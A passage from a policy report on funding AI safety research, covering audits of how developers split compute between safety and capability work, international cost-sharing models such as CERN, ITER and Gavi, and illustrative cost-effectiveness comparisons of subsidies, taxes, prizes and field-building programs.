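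The model also has only one developer, which has no aims of its own and does what the regulator tells it. In Gan's race model, developers met a 25% safety minimum by taking compute from customers and putting the rest into capability research. A separate minimum for customers, like the AI Futures Project's, would prevent that. Neither minimum controls how much compute a developer buys in total, and Gan assumes that the rule doesn't change that total.

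Safety research may be shorter of researchers than of compute. A developer that had to raise the safety share of its research compute from 6% to 25% within a few months might not have enough safety researchers to design useful experiments, and could meet the rule by running needlessly large ones. Donating some of the compute to university researchers would help, and automated research could eventually ease the shortage.

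### Telling safety work from capability work

Gan assumes that an inspector can see what every chip is doing. Developers do not yet keep records that would make this possible. Anthropic used best-effort labels to estimate safety's share of research compute, and it plans its compute as a single pool rather than task by task.

In November 2026 Larsen and Dean described how such accounts could work:

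1. The company records every job its chips run, including who started it, how long it took and, for research jobs, the code and data.
2. AI systems and staff classify each job as capability work or something else, and convert different kinds of chips into a common unit.
3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 projects that it says are not capability research. It chooses them at random, giving larger projects a greater chance.
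4. An outside auditor checks the records.

The random sample would catch large violations but could easily miss small ones. If 10% of the compute in the sampled category is really capability research, readers who always recognize such projects have a 96% chance of finding at least one among 30 descriptions. If only 2% is, the chance is about 45%. Repeating the sampling every two weeks would soon catch a company that kept cheating at that rate.

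Auditors need an inventory of a company's chips as well as a record of what each one does. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a developer can defeat almost any limit on AI research by doing the forbidden work on compute that auditors don't know about. Larsen and Dean consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, but estimate that further measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, the error could exceed a 5% minimum for safety.

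Classifying the work is harder than counting chips. Larsen and Dean count anything that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety. This definition suits a limit on capability research. They suggest a cap of 15% of compute, which they estimate would delay a rapid takeoff by about a year if the cap began in January 2027. The definition suits a safety minimum less well, because training from human feedback would not count toward the minimum, and an experiment that improved nothing would not count as capability research.

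The AI Futures Project would avoid having to classify most of the research by making companies publish the results and code from all research done with the safety share of their compute. Auditors could approve exceptions, such as for code that reveals a model's design, but would make sure companies published any capability advance. A company that used this compute for capability research would then give its results to competitors.

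Publication removes the competitive advantage of cheating, but it doesn't make safety research more attractive. The company has to spend the compute either way, so if a published capability result would still add $2 million to the value of its products and a published safety result would save it $1 million in accident costs, it would choose the capability project. Publication works best on developers that care mainly about staying ahead of rivals, because their rivals can use the published results too.

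Publication may also lead a company to keep its newest models and code out of safety experiments so as not to reveal them, which would make the research less relevant to the systems that matter most. The AI Futures Project suggests instead letting the work stay private while auditors check that it is safety research and estimate how much the company would gain by using its findings in new models. The government would then adjust the minimum according to those gains.

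Auditors would need to work inside the company to make such estimates. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators who have employee-like access, and that he wants legislation to include them. With that access, auditors could ask researchers why they ran an experiment and see which team used the results. If a project labeled as safety research keeps supplying code to the team that trains the next model, the auditors have good reason to reclassify it.

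## How countries could share the cost

When a government pays for safety research, or requires its developers to do it, its own taxpayers, companies and customers bear the cost, while people everywhere share the benefit. If several countries split the cost, each could gain more than it spends, but each would gain even more if only the others paid.

### Why each country waits for the others

Suppose ten equally large countries could each spend $1 billion a year on safety research, and each $1 billion lowers every country's expected losses by $300 million. If all ten pay, each spends $1 billion and avoids $3 billion in expected losses. But they face what economists call a prisoners' dilemma. Whatever the others do, a country that doesn't pay saves $1 billion and loses only $300 million of benefit, so none of them pays.

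Barrett points out in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that any state can refuse to sign a treaty or withdraw from it later, because there is no world government to enforce it. A treaty therefore has to make joining and staying worthwhile for each member.

Countries differ in size, and a large one may have enough at stake to pay alone. Shulman and Thornley offer arithmetic suggesting that the United States does. Blomquist and colleagues say great powers might supply safety this way, for example by enforcing standards that mainly serve their own interests, but warn that powers acting separately may provoke one another into racing.

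### Matching, thresholds and benefits for members

With a matching pledge, a country promises to add to whatever others give. In the example, a country breaks even only if each dollar it pays leads to $3.33 of research, so each dollar would have to attract another $2.33 from others. American law applies a weaker form of matching to the Global Fund, which pays for work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. The United States may provide at most a third of the fund's money, so every two dollars from other donors allow one more American dollar. Matching changes what other donors give only if they believe the matching country would otherwise withhold its money.

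A minimum-participation rule keeps a treaty from taking effect until enough countries have joined. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, could take effect only after at least 11 countries that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption of those chemicals had joined. According to *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015), almost all international environmental treaties have a rule of this kind. The table shows the rule's effect in the ten-country example.

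| Members required | Net gain for each member | Gain for each country outside |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $0.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 8 | $1.4 billion | $2.4 billion |
| 10 | $2.0 billion | no country is outside |

If the treaty needs all ten countries, each has good reason to sign, because refusing means giving up $2 billion. A lower threshold is easier to reach, but each country would rather stay out of the treaty than join. If countries decide in turn, the early ones can decline, knowing that the last ones will have to join.

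A threshold of ten also depends on a doubtful threat that the other nine countries will stop if one refuses. They would still gain $1.7 billion each by going ahead without it, so the country that refuses can expect them to lower the threshold. Barrett considers this a serious problem because countries do renegotiate treaties, as they did several times with the Montreal Protocol in its first decade or so. If countries in the example can renegotiate, only a group of four is secure. When one of the four leaves, the remaining three would each lose $0.1 billion by continuing, so they stop, and the country that left loses its gain too.

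Larger benefits can make cooperation harder. If each $1 billion of research were worth $600 million to every country instead of $300 million, two countries would be enough to make paying worthwhile, so the secure group would shrink from four to two and achieve 20% of the possible gain instead of 40%. Barrett concludes more generally that when the gains are largest, deterring free riding takes the harshest penalties, which countries are least likely to impose because the penalties would hurt them too. This is discouraging for AI safety, where the potential gains are very large.

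Reserving some benefits for members avoids the problem, because a country that stays out loses them whatever the others do. In the example, these benefits would have to be worth more than $700 million a year to each member. The Montreal Protocol's members threatened to restrict trade with countries that stayed out. Barrett argues that this threat was believable because production would otherwise have moved to those countries, which gave members their own reasons to carry it out. When Russia threatened to break the rules, the members hinted at trade restrictions, and Russia backed down. But in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) find that linking trade to a public good creates, at best, a coordination game, in which a country wants to join only if enough others do.

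Trade restrictions would be hard to use against the countries that matter most for AI. A small country that stopped buying American chips or AI services to press the United States to contribute would mostly hurt itself. A research fund could instead attract members with research contracts, computing time, staff positions and a vote on priorities. It should share its findings with non-members, because members are still at risk if developers elsewhere can't use the safeguards.

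### Five institutions that share costs

Governments have shared the cost of research and other public goods for decades. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in France, are research projects. The Multilateral Fund of the Montreal Protocol, the Global Fund and the vaccine alliance Gavi mostly pay to deploy existing technology, so they more closely resemble a fund that would help AI developers apply known safeguards.

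| Institution | Who pays | Formula | Who decides | Who gets the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | 25 member states, with small sums from associates | National income | Council with one vote per member | Everyone, through publication |
| ITER | Europe and six other members | 45.6% for Europe and 9.1% for each of the others, mostly in equipment | Council of the seven members | The members, who share the know-how |
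| Multilateral Fund | Richer countries in the Montreal Protocol | The United Nations scale, based mainly on income | Committee of seven richer and seven poorer countries | Poorer countries, as money to replace harmful chemicals |
| Global Fund | Governments, foundations and companies | None; donors choose what to pledge every three years | Board divided equally between donors and recipients | Health programs in poorer countries |
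| Gavi's vaccine bonds | Governments | None; donors sign binding pledges for up to 20 years or more | Gavi chooses the programs, and a separate board oversees the bonds | Children in poorer countries |

CERN says its members will contribute about 1.23 billion Swiss francs (roughly $1.5 billion) for 2026. Germany pays 20.4% and Estonia 0.17%. Germany, Britain, France and Italy together pay 58% but have only four of the 25 votes. Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), the council sets shares from each country's average national income over three years, and may cap any member's share or reduce it in special circumstances. A country that owes more than two years' contributions loses its vote unless the other members excuse it.

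The convention also requires a country that joins late to make a special contribution toward what the other members have already spent on buildings and machines, which reduces their bills. An AI safety fund could copy this rule so that countries wouldn't save money by joining after the research was done. When CERN's council waived half a million francs of Ukraine's contribution for 2022 because of hardship, the other members covered it in proportion to their shares under the formula.

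CERN works partly because its members want the same machine and its discoveries have little immediate commercial or military value. CERN does no military work and publishes its results, but AI safety research would be much more sensitive.

Members of the ITER fusion reactor project pay mainly by supplying components, systems and buildings, according to Nuclear Engineering International. This makes joining more attractive, since most of what a member spends goes to its own companies. India pays the same share as the United States, whose economy is more than seven times as large.

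When seven members build one machine, one faulty part can also stop everyone's work. Engineers found cracks in cooling pipes and had to replace about 23 kilometers of them. Steel sections of the reactor vessel arrived misshapen, with gaps of up to two centimeters where they should have met. One section was already in place, so workers had to lift out a 440-tonne assembly and take it apart. Becoulet's presentation on the new schedule also lists Covid, unrealistic plans and trouble with the regulator.

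ITER's reactor was originally due to start in 2018, but substantial research is now due to begin in 2034 and full operation in 2039. Science|Business' *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER* puts the end of the project at 2059 instead of 2042. The estimated cost of Europe's share has risen by €4.2 billion to €25.8 billion, as Feore (2026) reports in *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global*. Performance has improved since members adopted a more realistic plan in 2024. Workers installed the sixth of nine vessel sections almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026).

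Countries could contribute to an AI safety fund partly in computing time with less risk of this kind, because one hour on a chip can usually replace another, while a missing section of a reactor has no substitute.

**The Multilateral Fund.** Richer countries agreed to contribute $965 million for 2024 to 2026. The fund pays poorer countries' extra costs of giving up ozone-damaging chemicals, such as the cost of refitting a refrigerator factory. Barrett argues that these payments could not have held the ozone treaty together alone, because someone still had to make the rich countries pay. The threat of trade restrictions enforced the treaty, and the payments made it fair to apply that threat to poor countries too. A similar approach for AI would help developers in poorer countries pay for safeguards before requiring them.

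The Global Fund relies on voluntary pledges, which can raise far more than CERN collects but which donors can quickly reduce. Donors pledged $15.7 billion in 2022 and $11.3 billion at the next summit, in November 2025, when the target was $18 billion. Earlier in 2025, the fund cut $1.43 billion from grants it had already approved because it expected less money than donors had promised. Although a clinic can sometimes find another donor, a research group that loses its funding halfway through a project may permanently lose its staff.

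Since 2006, governments have signed legally binding pledges to pay Gavi, the vaccine alliance, over many years. A separate organization, the International Finance Facility for Immunisation, sells bonds backed by those pledges, gives Gavi the cash at once, and repays investors as the governments' money arrives. The first bond raised $1 billion. The facility's credit rating depends on its donors' credit, so it fell when large donors' ratings fell.

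Borrowing against promised contributions suits AI safety because early research is worth more than later research. Suppose countries promised $500 million a year for 20 years and a fund could borrow against the promise at 4% interest. The fund could spend about $6.8 billion immediately. The governments would pay $10 billion in total, including about $3.2 billion in interest. That is a reasonable price if the most dangerous period is only a few years away, but a poor one if the field can't yet use that much money well.

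### Dividing a $10 billion fund

The next table divides $10 billion a year among ten large economies. The first column uses the International Monetary Fund's October 2025 estimates of each country's 2025 GDP, which is close to national income. The second uses Epoch AI's 2025 finding that about 75% of the computing power in the large AI clusters it tracked was in the United States and about 15% in China. Estimates for other countries vary widely depending on which data centers are counted, so the table divides the remaining 10% among them by GDP.

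| Country | By national income | By AI compute | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $3.95 billion | $7.50 billion | $1 billion |
| China | $2.50 billion | $1.50 billion | $1 billion |
| Germany | $0.65 billion | $0.18 billion | $1 billion |
| Japan | $0.55 billion | $0.16 billion | $1 billion |
| India | $0.53 billion | $0.15 billion | $1 billion |
| United Kingdom | $0.52 billion | $0.15 billion | $1 billion |
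| France | $0.44 billion | $0.12 billion | $1 billion |
| Italy | $0.32 billion | $0.09 billion | $1 billion |
| Canada | $0.30 billion | $0.08 billion | $1 billion |
| South Korea | $0.25 billion | $0.07 billion | $1 billion |

Under the income formula, every country pays about 0.013% of its GDP. The formula is easy to calculate and hard to manipulate, and governments already accept it at CERN and the United Nations. If every country paid the same amount instead, South Korea would pay about 16 times as large a share of its GDP as the United States, so equal payments suit only a small group of similar countries.

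Charging by compute comes closest to making those who create the risk pay for reducing it. But the United States would pay three quarters of the cost and would be unlikely to accept only a tenth of the votes. Countries would also have a reason to underreport their data centers, and companies' data centers often serve customers abroad. Compute could still be a good basis for a surcharge on top of income-based contributions, once auditors can count chips reliably.

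Large contributors often insist on a cap. If no country had to pay more than 25% of the total, the United States and China would pay $2.5 billion each under the income formula, and the other eight would pay 41% more than in the table. Germany's share, for example, would rise from $0.65 billion to $0.91 billion.

### Proposals for AI

The most ambitious funding proposal came from Chinese and Western scientists who met in Venice in September 2024 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls for Global AI Safety and Verification Funds, to which states, philanthropists, companies and experts would contribute. The funds would support basic safety research and ways to check the claims that developers, and eventually states, make about their AI systems, without exposing their secrets.

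Published versions of the statement differ on how large the funds should become. In one, they should reach "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development, while the version Gardels quotes in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* sets a target of a third. Either would be much more than $10 billion a year. OpenAI alone planned to buy $50 billion of compute in 2026. If it used half of that for research and development, a third of that half would be $8.3 billion.

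IDAIS suggests that countries could make access to their markets conditional on meeting global safety standards, the kind of pressure that worked in the Montreal Protocol. It doesn't propose a formula for contributions or say who would choose the projects. The signatories were scientists and policy experts who could not commit any government's money.

Other proposals are for a laboratory, often called a "CERN for AI." The phrase is used both for an open European research center that would catch up with American companies and for a secure international laboratory that would do the most dangerous research in place of private developers. A 2025 blueprint from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, estimated that a European version would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years. Much of that would pay for computing power and for building advanced systems,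 so only part would count as safety research.

One campaigner's plan, the *Global Public Benefit AI Lab*, would have participating states control a consortium with private AI companies. Sovereign wealth funds and pension funds would provide capital, partly through non-voting shares. The companies would aim both to benefit humanity and to raise their own stock valuations. Non-voting shares limit investors' formal power, but a lab that has to earn them a return would still have a reason to put capabilities ahead of safety.

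The International Network of AI Safety Institutes coordinates its members' work but has no power to collect contributions from them. Technical bodies from nine countries and the European Commission launched it in San Francisco in 2024. The founding countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not China.

### What governments have committed

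As of late 2026, no treaty required any country to pay for AI safety research. When the network launched, NIST announced the results of a first joint testing exercise and more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, such as realistic fake images. The nearest thing to a common fund is the Alignment Project, whose £27 million is less than 0.4% of the $10 billion in the example.

Larger public sums are mostly national or for purposes other than safety research. In November 2025 the European Commission launched a roughly €107 million pilot of RAISE, a project it has compared to CERN. RAISE mainly supports the use of AI in science. In February 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a $3 billion global fund for AI, which would pay for skills, data and computing power in poorer countries.

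Governments have cooperated more readily on assessing the evidence. Over 30 countries and international organizations, including China, nominated advisers for the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues. The United States does not appear on the list. This cooperation is weak evidence that the same governments would pay into a large fund, because sharing work on a report costs little and gives nobody a technical advantage.

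### Rivals, secrets and private models

The United States and China have most of the world's AI compute and the most reason to distrust each other. ITER, an international fusion project, shows that rivals can still share scientific work. Both countries are members, and Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reports that Russia has kept its place despite European sanctions. But fusion power is decades away from changing the military balance, while a safety method that lets a developer train and use stronger AI systems could change it within months.

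IDAIS asks states to treat AI safety as a cooperative area, separate from their competition over capabilities. Safety and capabilities research overlap, so states can't do this for all safety research, but it seems feasible for some. Tests for dangerous behavior and methods of verifying an agreement mostly help countries trust one another. A joint fund could start with those and leave training methods to national programs. If a joint fund is too ambitious, American and Chinese funders could each pay for their own projects from a shared list of priorities and publish the results, without either sending money to the other.

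Some safety findings are too dangerous to publish. CERN's convention lets members withhold information when sharing it would harm their security, but a similar exception for AI safety would cover a large part of the research. A fund governed by rival states could not keep dangerous findings secret from any of them, because their delegates would oversee the work. The fund would do better to pay only for research it can publish and leave the most sensitive tests to national institutes.

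Unlike CERN, an international fund would also lack control over its main instrument, because private companies own the most capable AI models. Neither the fund nor most of its members could force these companies to give outside researchers access. The United States could do so for companies on its territory, and might offer this access as part of its contribution. Computing time, model access and staff could count toward a country's share if the members agreed on their value, preferably at cost rather than list price.

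Countries without leading AI developers can still contribute. At a panel summarized in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, Eileen Donahoe cited the Singapore Consensus, a shared list of research priorities, as an example. These countries could also pool their purchasing power and make access for researchers a condition of large government contracts.

Time may be the hardest obstacle. CERN's founders signed its convention in July 1953, and the convention took effect 15 months later, with most of the construction still to come. ITER's builders started work in 2010 and expect to begin substantial research in 2034. If OpenAI and Anthropic automate AI research by 2028, as their leaders expect, a laboratory that governments began negotiating now could easily open after its work would have mattered most.

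### One laboratory or a grant-making fund

A central laboratory could concentrate more computing power than any university can afford, protect sensitive work at a single site, and keep a team together for years. For problems where only the best effort counts, one excellent group may achieve more than many small ones.

The strongest argument for a laboratory is that it could study frontier models of its own, but this would take far more money than the proposals provide. Even if it spent the entire $10 billion a year on compute, that would be only a fifth of what OpenAI planned to spend in 2026. Its models would fall behind, and it would need access to private ones, as a fund would. If governments gave it enough to keep up, they would add another competitor to the race unless they also stopped the existing developers from continuing on their own.

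Unlike a research fund, a joint laboratory that replaced the race between private companies could remove the pressure to cut corners. But that benefit would come from the agreement to stop competing, which the United States and China would both have to enforce on their own companies. Building a laboratory first would not produce that agreement, though governments that could reach it might choose to build one afterward.

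A fund can begin sooner than a shared facility like ITER because researchers, universities and data centers already exist. Its members don't need to agree on a site, and it can support several competing approaches and stop paying for those that fail. If one research group falls behind, the others can continue, whereas a delay in one of ITER's interlocking parts can hold up the rest. The main danger is that each member will demand that its own researchers receive as much as it paid in. Some return helps to keep members, but guaranteeing a full return would turn the fund into separate national programs with an extra layer of administration. Expert panels should choose most projects on merit, and any benefits reserved for members could be mainly computing time and training.

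For most alignment research, a fund therefore looks like a better first investment than a joint laboratory. Verification is the main exception. Governments that don't trust one another would all need to trust a device that proves how a data center is using its chips, so their engineers may need to take it apart and attack it in the same room. A small joint laboratory would suit that work and would not need to train frontier models.

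The fund could start without the United States and China. If the other eight countries in the table contributed the same 0.013% of GDP, they would raise about $3.5 billion a year, nearly twice what charities expected to give to AI safety in 2026. The United States and China would at first benefit without paying, but if either joined later, a late-entry charge like CERN's would let the eight recover part of the cost. Long, binding pledges would protect the research from sudden cuts like those the Global Fund has suffered.

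## Which instrument lowers risk most per dollar

A government that wants to make AI safer could contribute to an international fund, pay for domestic grants, subsidize developers or offer prizes, all of which cost money. It could also tax capability research, which raises money. Anyone ranking these options by how much risk they remove per dollar must first decide whose dollars to count.

- **The government's budget** is what the treasury pays out minus what it collects.
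- **The cost to society** is the value of whatever the researchers, chips and electricity would otherwise have produced. If the government pays a company for research it would have done anyway, the budget shrinks, but society as a whole gives up nothing.
- **The cost to developers** affects how hard they will lobby against a policy, and whether they will move abroad to avoid it.

A tax costs the budget less than nothing, but society still loses the projects that developers cancel because of it.

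### An illustrative comparison

Suppose the total hazard over the dangerous period is

H = 0.10536 · (C/500)^0.2 · S^(−0.1)

where C is spending on capability research and S is spending on safety research, both in billions of dollars. At the start, C is 500 and S is 1, so the probability of catastrophe, 1 − exp(−H), is 10%. Doubling capability spending raises the hazard by about 15%, and doubling safety spending lowers it by about 7%. All these figures are illustrative, so the results below are too.

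A $1 billion subsidy pays the full cost of $1 billion of safety research. If additionality is 60%, $0.6 billion of that research is new. S rises to 1.6, and the risk falls from 10.0% to 9.56%.

To lower the risk as much, a tax would have to cut capability spending to about $395 billion. The required rate depends on how strongly developers respond to prices. If demand is unit-elastic, developers keep their total outlay, including the tax, at $500 billion. A tax at rate t then leaves 500/(1 + t) for capability research, so the rate must be about 26%. The government collects $105 billion, but the tax costs developers 500 · ln(1 + t), or about $118 billion. The $13 billion difference is society's loss from the canceled projects, before counting any benefit from lower risk.

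| Policy | Fall in risk | Effect on the budget | Cost to society | Effect on developers | Fall in risk per $1 billion of cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion subsidy | 0.44 points | −$1 billion | $0.6 billion | +$0.4 billion | 0.73 points |
| 1% tax | 0.019 points | +$5 billion | $0.025 billion | −$5 billion | 0.76 points |
| 5% tax | 0.092 points | +$24 billion | $0.59 billion | −$24 billion | 0.16 points |
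| 26% tax | 0.44 points | +$105 billion | $13 billion | −$118 billion | 0.03 points |

The 1% tax lowers risk the most per dollar, by a narrow margin, because it stops only projects that were barely worth doing. But the loss to society grows roughly with the square of the tax rate, so a tax high enough to cost society $1 billion would lower risk less per dollar. The 5% tax costs society about as much as the subsidy but lowers risk only about a fifth as much.

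A small tax is more useful for the money it raises than for its direct effect on risk. If the government spent the $5 billion from the 1% tax on safety research, again with 60% additionality, the risk would fall to about 8.75%. Only about 0.02 percentage points of that fall would come from the tax itself.

Paying for the subsidy out of ordinary taxes would make it somewhat less cost-effective, because those taxes discourage work and investment. If each dollar raised costs the economy another 30 cents, the subsidy costs society $0.9 billion and lowers the risk by 0.48 points per $1 billion.

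A policy with a poor ratio can still be worth adopting. If a catastrophe would cost society $100 trillion, as in earlier examples, lowering its probability by 0.44 percentage points is worth about $440 billion. The 26% tax would be well worth its $13 billion cost, even though the subsidy achieves the same reduction for far less. A government could reasonably start with the subsidy and add the tax.

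### What reverses the ranking

Leakage alone can make the subsidy lower risk more per dollar than the small tax does. If half of the taxed activity moves abroad and is just as dangerous there, the 1% tax lowers risk by only 0.38 points per $1 billion of cost to society.

The subsidy loses its advantage if the field already has plenty of money. Suppose safety spending is $20 billion and the risk is still 10%. Another $0.6 billion of research adds 3% to the total instead of 60%, and the $1 billion subsidy lowers the risk by only about 0.03 points. The 1% tax then lowers risk much more per dollar, even with leakage.

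Low additionality is a bigger problem for the government's budget than for society. At 15% additionality, the $1 billion subsidy lowers the risk by 0.13 points instead of 0.44, but it uses only $0.15 billion of society's resources. The other $0.85 billion is a transfer to developers. They might spend it on capability research, but in this example that would barely change the risk, because at the starting point one more dollar of safety research offsets about $250 of capability spending.

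The case for the tax depends on the assumption that capability spending increases danger. If the exponent on C were 0.05 instead of 0.2, each tax would achieve about a quarter as much. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, more expensive compute can even make developers less safe when the safety-performance tradeoff is weak.

The starting risk, which people argue about most, hardly affects the ranking. If it were 1% instead of 10%, every policy in the table would lower risk by roughly a tenth as much. That could change whether a policy is worth having, but not which one lowers risk most per dollar.

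### How quickly the returns diminish

In the example, the first few billion dollars of safety research do most of the good.

| Safety spending | Risk | Effect of another $1 billion of research |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10.0% | −0.64 points |
| $5 billion | 8.6% | −0.15 points |
| $20 billion | 7.5% | −0.035 points |
| $100 billion | 6.4% | −0.006 points |

There are good reasons to expect returns per dollar to decline somewhat as funding grows. *Cross-Cause Fund our first distribution round*, an update from a charitable fund that gives to several causes, explains that funders tend to support the best opportunities first. Skilled researchers are also scarce, so some of any extra money goes to raising their pay. Gan's models assume diminishing returns to compute used for safety.

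The steepness of the decline is a matter of judgment. Rethink Priorities, the research group that runs the fund, draws a curve for each charity it supports, using its own assessments and the opinions of outside experts and fund managers. But its recommended split assumes a total budget of $200 million, so the curves don't help much in predicting what a government could do with billions.

The choice of formula can affect the estimate more than any number in it. In the earlier model of voluntary spending, each $10 billion removed 63% of the remaining risk, however much developers had already spent. Under that formula, $0.6 billion of new research would lower a 10% risk by about 0.58 points even if safety spending were already $20 billion. The formula in this section gives 0.03 points, about a twentieth as much. Nobody has data that could show which formula is more accurate.

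### Prizes, compulsory shares and joint funds

On average, a prize costs the government about as much as a well-chosen grant if entrants can't game the test for winning it. If they can, the prize lowers risk less per dollar than the grant. Society also pays for the losing teams' work, a cost that doesn't appear in the government's accounts.

A compulsory safety share looks best if only government spending counts, because the government pays only for enforcement. If a rule made developers raise their safety spending from $1 billion to $1.6 billion, the risk would fall by the same 0.44 points as with the subsidy and society would give up the same $0.6 billion, but developers would pay it. If a third of that increase were capability research relabeled as safety work, only $0.4 billion would be new safety spending, and the risk would fall by less.

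An international fund gives each country more research per dollar it contributes, though it doesn't make the research cheaper for the world. In the earlier $10 billion example, the United States would pay $3.95 billion under the income formula, so other countries would add about $1.53 to each American dollar. This is a gain only if those countries would not have paid for the research anyway.

### Published estimates for safety research

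A few researchers have tried to estimate what safety research achieves per dollar. They often express the answer as the cost of lowering the risk by one basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point). The subsidy in the example costs the government about $23 million per basis point.

Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022), in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, compared AI safety research with preparing foods that need little sunlight, for use after a disaster such as a nuclear war. Their estimate for AI safety has four steps:

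1. They estimate how much of humanity's long-term potential AI puts at risk, which comes to about 6% on average.
2. They estimate how much of that loss the field would avert by doing twice as much work. Their range is 0.1% to 10%, with an average of 3%.
3. They divide this among an expected 500 researchers. They then multiply by about 1.4, because the first additional researcher achieves more than the last, and by 2.3, because each new researcher attracts others.
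4. They divide by the cost of a researcher's career, about $6 million.

Multiplying the averages gives a reduction in risk of about 0.2 percentage points per $1 billion. The full calculation draws each input from a range and gives anything from 0.002 to 1 percentage point per $1 billion, or $10 million to $5 billion per basis point. These estimates apply to money added after the field has received $3 billion.

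The estimate leaves out the salaries of the extra researchers each recruit attracts. Denkenberger and colleagues, who work on resilient foods themselves, acknowledge that this may make AI safety look too cheap. Even so, in one version of the model, they find it 84% likely that the hundred-millionth dollar spent on resilient foods would do more good than a dollar spent on AI safety research. They are comparing a field with almost no funding to one with billions, so diminishing returns account for part of the difference.

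In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, NunoSempere (2026) starts from the whole field instead of one researcher. If 1,000 people work for five years at $100,000 each per year and lower the risk by 0.2 percentage points, the total cost is $500 million, or $25 million per basis point. NunoSempere uses ranges for each of these figures, including a total risk reduction of 0.01% to 2%, and gets $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point.

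The range is so wide that the choice of average matters. NunoSempere's median cost is about $27 million per basis point. The mean is about $94 billion, because in a few simulations the research achieves almost nothing. A funder who wants the largest expected reduction in risk should average the reduction per dollar instead, which gives about $7 million per basis point.

NunoSempere wrote the analysis a few years before posting it in July 2026, so its figures for the size of the field are out of date. SoGive, which commissioned it, suspected that the field had reduced risk more than NunoSempere assumed, with fewer people and at a higher cost per person. NunoSempere chose the 2% upper limit by intuition.

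The post also collects earlier figures. Linch, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested $100 million to $1 billion per basis point, based on a gut feeling about available grants. The default settings of a Rethink Priorities model included a hypothetical project that would cost $8 billion to $20 billion and lower existential risk by 0.6%. NunoSempere converts this to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point, but dividing the total cost by 60 basis points gives $133 million to $333 million.

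| Estimate | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|
| NunoSempere, technical safety research | $1.8 million to $1.25 billion |
| Denkenberger and colleagues, at the $3 billion margin | $10 million to $5 billion |
| Linch, available grants | $100 million to $1 billion |
| Rethink Priorities, hypothetical large project | $133 million to $333 million |

These estimates come from a small community whose members read one another's work, so they are not independent evidence. They also measure slightly different things. Denkenberger and colleagues count lost long-term potential, for example, while NunoSempere mostly counts extinction.

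Dividing a field's total achievement by its budget gives the average effect of a dollar, but a funder needs to know the effect of the next dollar. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* made this objection to a similar calculation, pointing out that 500 researchers probably have much more than half the chance of success that 1,000 would have. In this section's example, raising safety spending from $1 billion to $20 billion lowers the risk by an average of 0.13 points per $1 billion, but a further $1 billion lowers it by only 0.035 points.

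The research could also do harm. NunoSempere notes that people worried about AI risk helped create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose success attracted less careful imitators. If a project has a 10% chance of raising the risk by as much as it would otherwise lower it, its expected benefit falls by a fifth.

The cost of a basis point also differs from its value. Coefficient Giving, under its former name, once estimated that preventing a catastrophe was worth $200 trillion, or $20 billion per basis point. A donor can use that figure to choose between AI safety and global health, but nobody should pay $20 billion for a basis point available for $27 million. By Shulman and Thornley's arithmetic, a basis point is worth about $65 billion to Americans. Even the highest cost in the table would pass their test, provided the research lowers risk at all.

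### Published estimates for field-building

Some programs try to increase the number of safety researchers instead of paying for particular research. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* and a companion analysis of programs for professionals use models built for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. They measure benefits in quality-adjusted research years, each roughly a year's work by a research scientist of average ability on making AI models robust to deliberate attacks. Work counts for more when the researcher is more able or the topic is more relevant, and for less when it happens later.

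| Program | Cost | Adjusted research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for students | $9 million | 4.7 |
| Online-era course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 19 |
| One PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 35 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 140 |
| One talented research scientist for a year | $500,000 | 170 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 340 |
| Prize for detecting hidden triggers in models | $65,000 | 390 |
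| Workshop at a leading AI conference | $110,000 | 3,300 |
| Social event at the same conference | $5,200 | 29,000 |

In these models, the prize produces more than twice as much per dollar as paying the scientist directly, but this depends on assuming that about 2% of entrants' later research moves to more useful topics. The scientist's one year counts as 84 adjusted years, mainly because the models treat the scientist as ten times as able as the average researcher and the topic as ten times as relevant.

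The social event's result is the hardest to believe, because it implies that a gathering costing about $15 a head produces roughly half an adjusted research year per guest. A reader who ran the code found this surprising and could not see where some of the inputs came from. Even if the figure is right, a government couldn't spend $1 billion on social events at conferences.

The models also discount research by 20% for each year that it comes later, on the grounds that early work shapes a young field. A year of research now is then worth about six years of research eight years from now, which greatly lowers the estimated value of programs for students. Assuming instead that later research will be more useful, because it can study more advanced systems, could reverse that ranking. Estimating the effect on catastrophic risk requires a further assumption about how much each year of research reduces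 it.

### Evidence and judgment

| Quantity | Value in the example | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety spending | $1 billion | Records of charitable giving, but little data from developers |
| Capability spending | $500 billion | Illustrative, though some companies' budgets are known |
| Additionality | 60% | Studies of research subsidies in other fields |
| Developers' response to a tax | Unit-elastic | Studies of research tax credits, mostly at smaller firms |
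| Leakage | None, or half | Judgment |
| Starting risk | 10% | Surveys and other expert opinion |
| Effect of capability spending on hazard | Exponent of 0.2 | Judgment |
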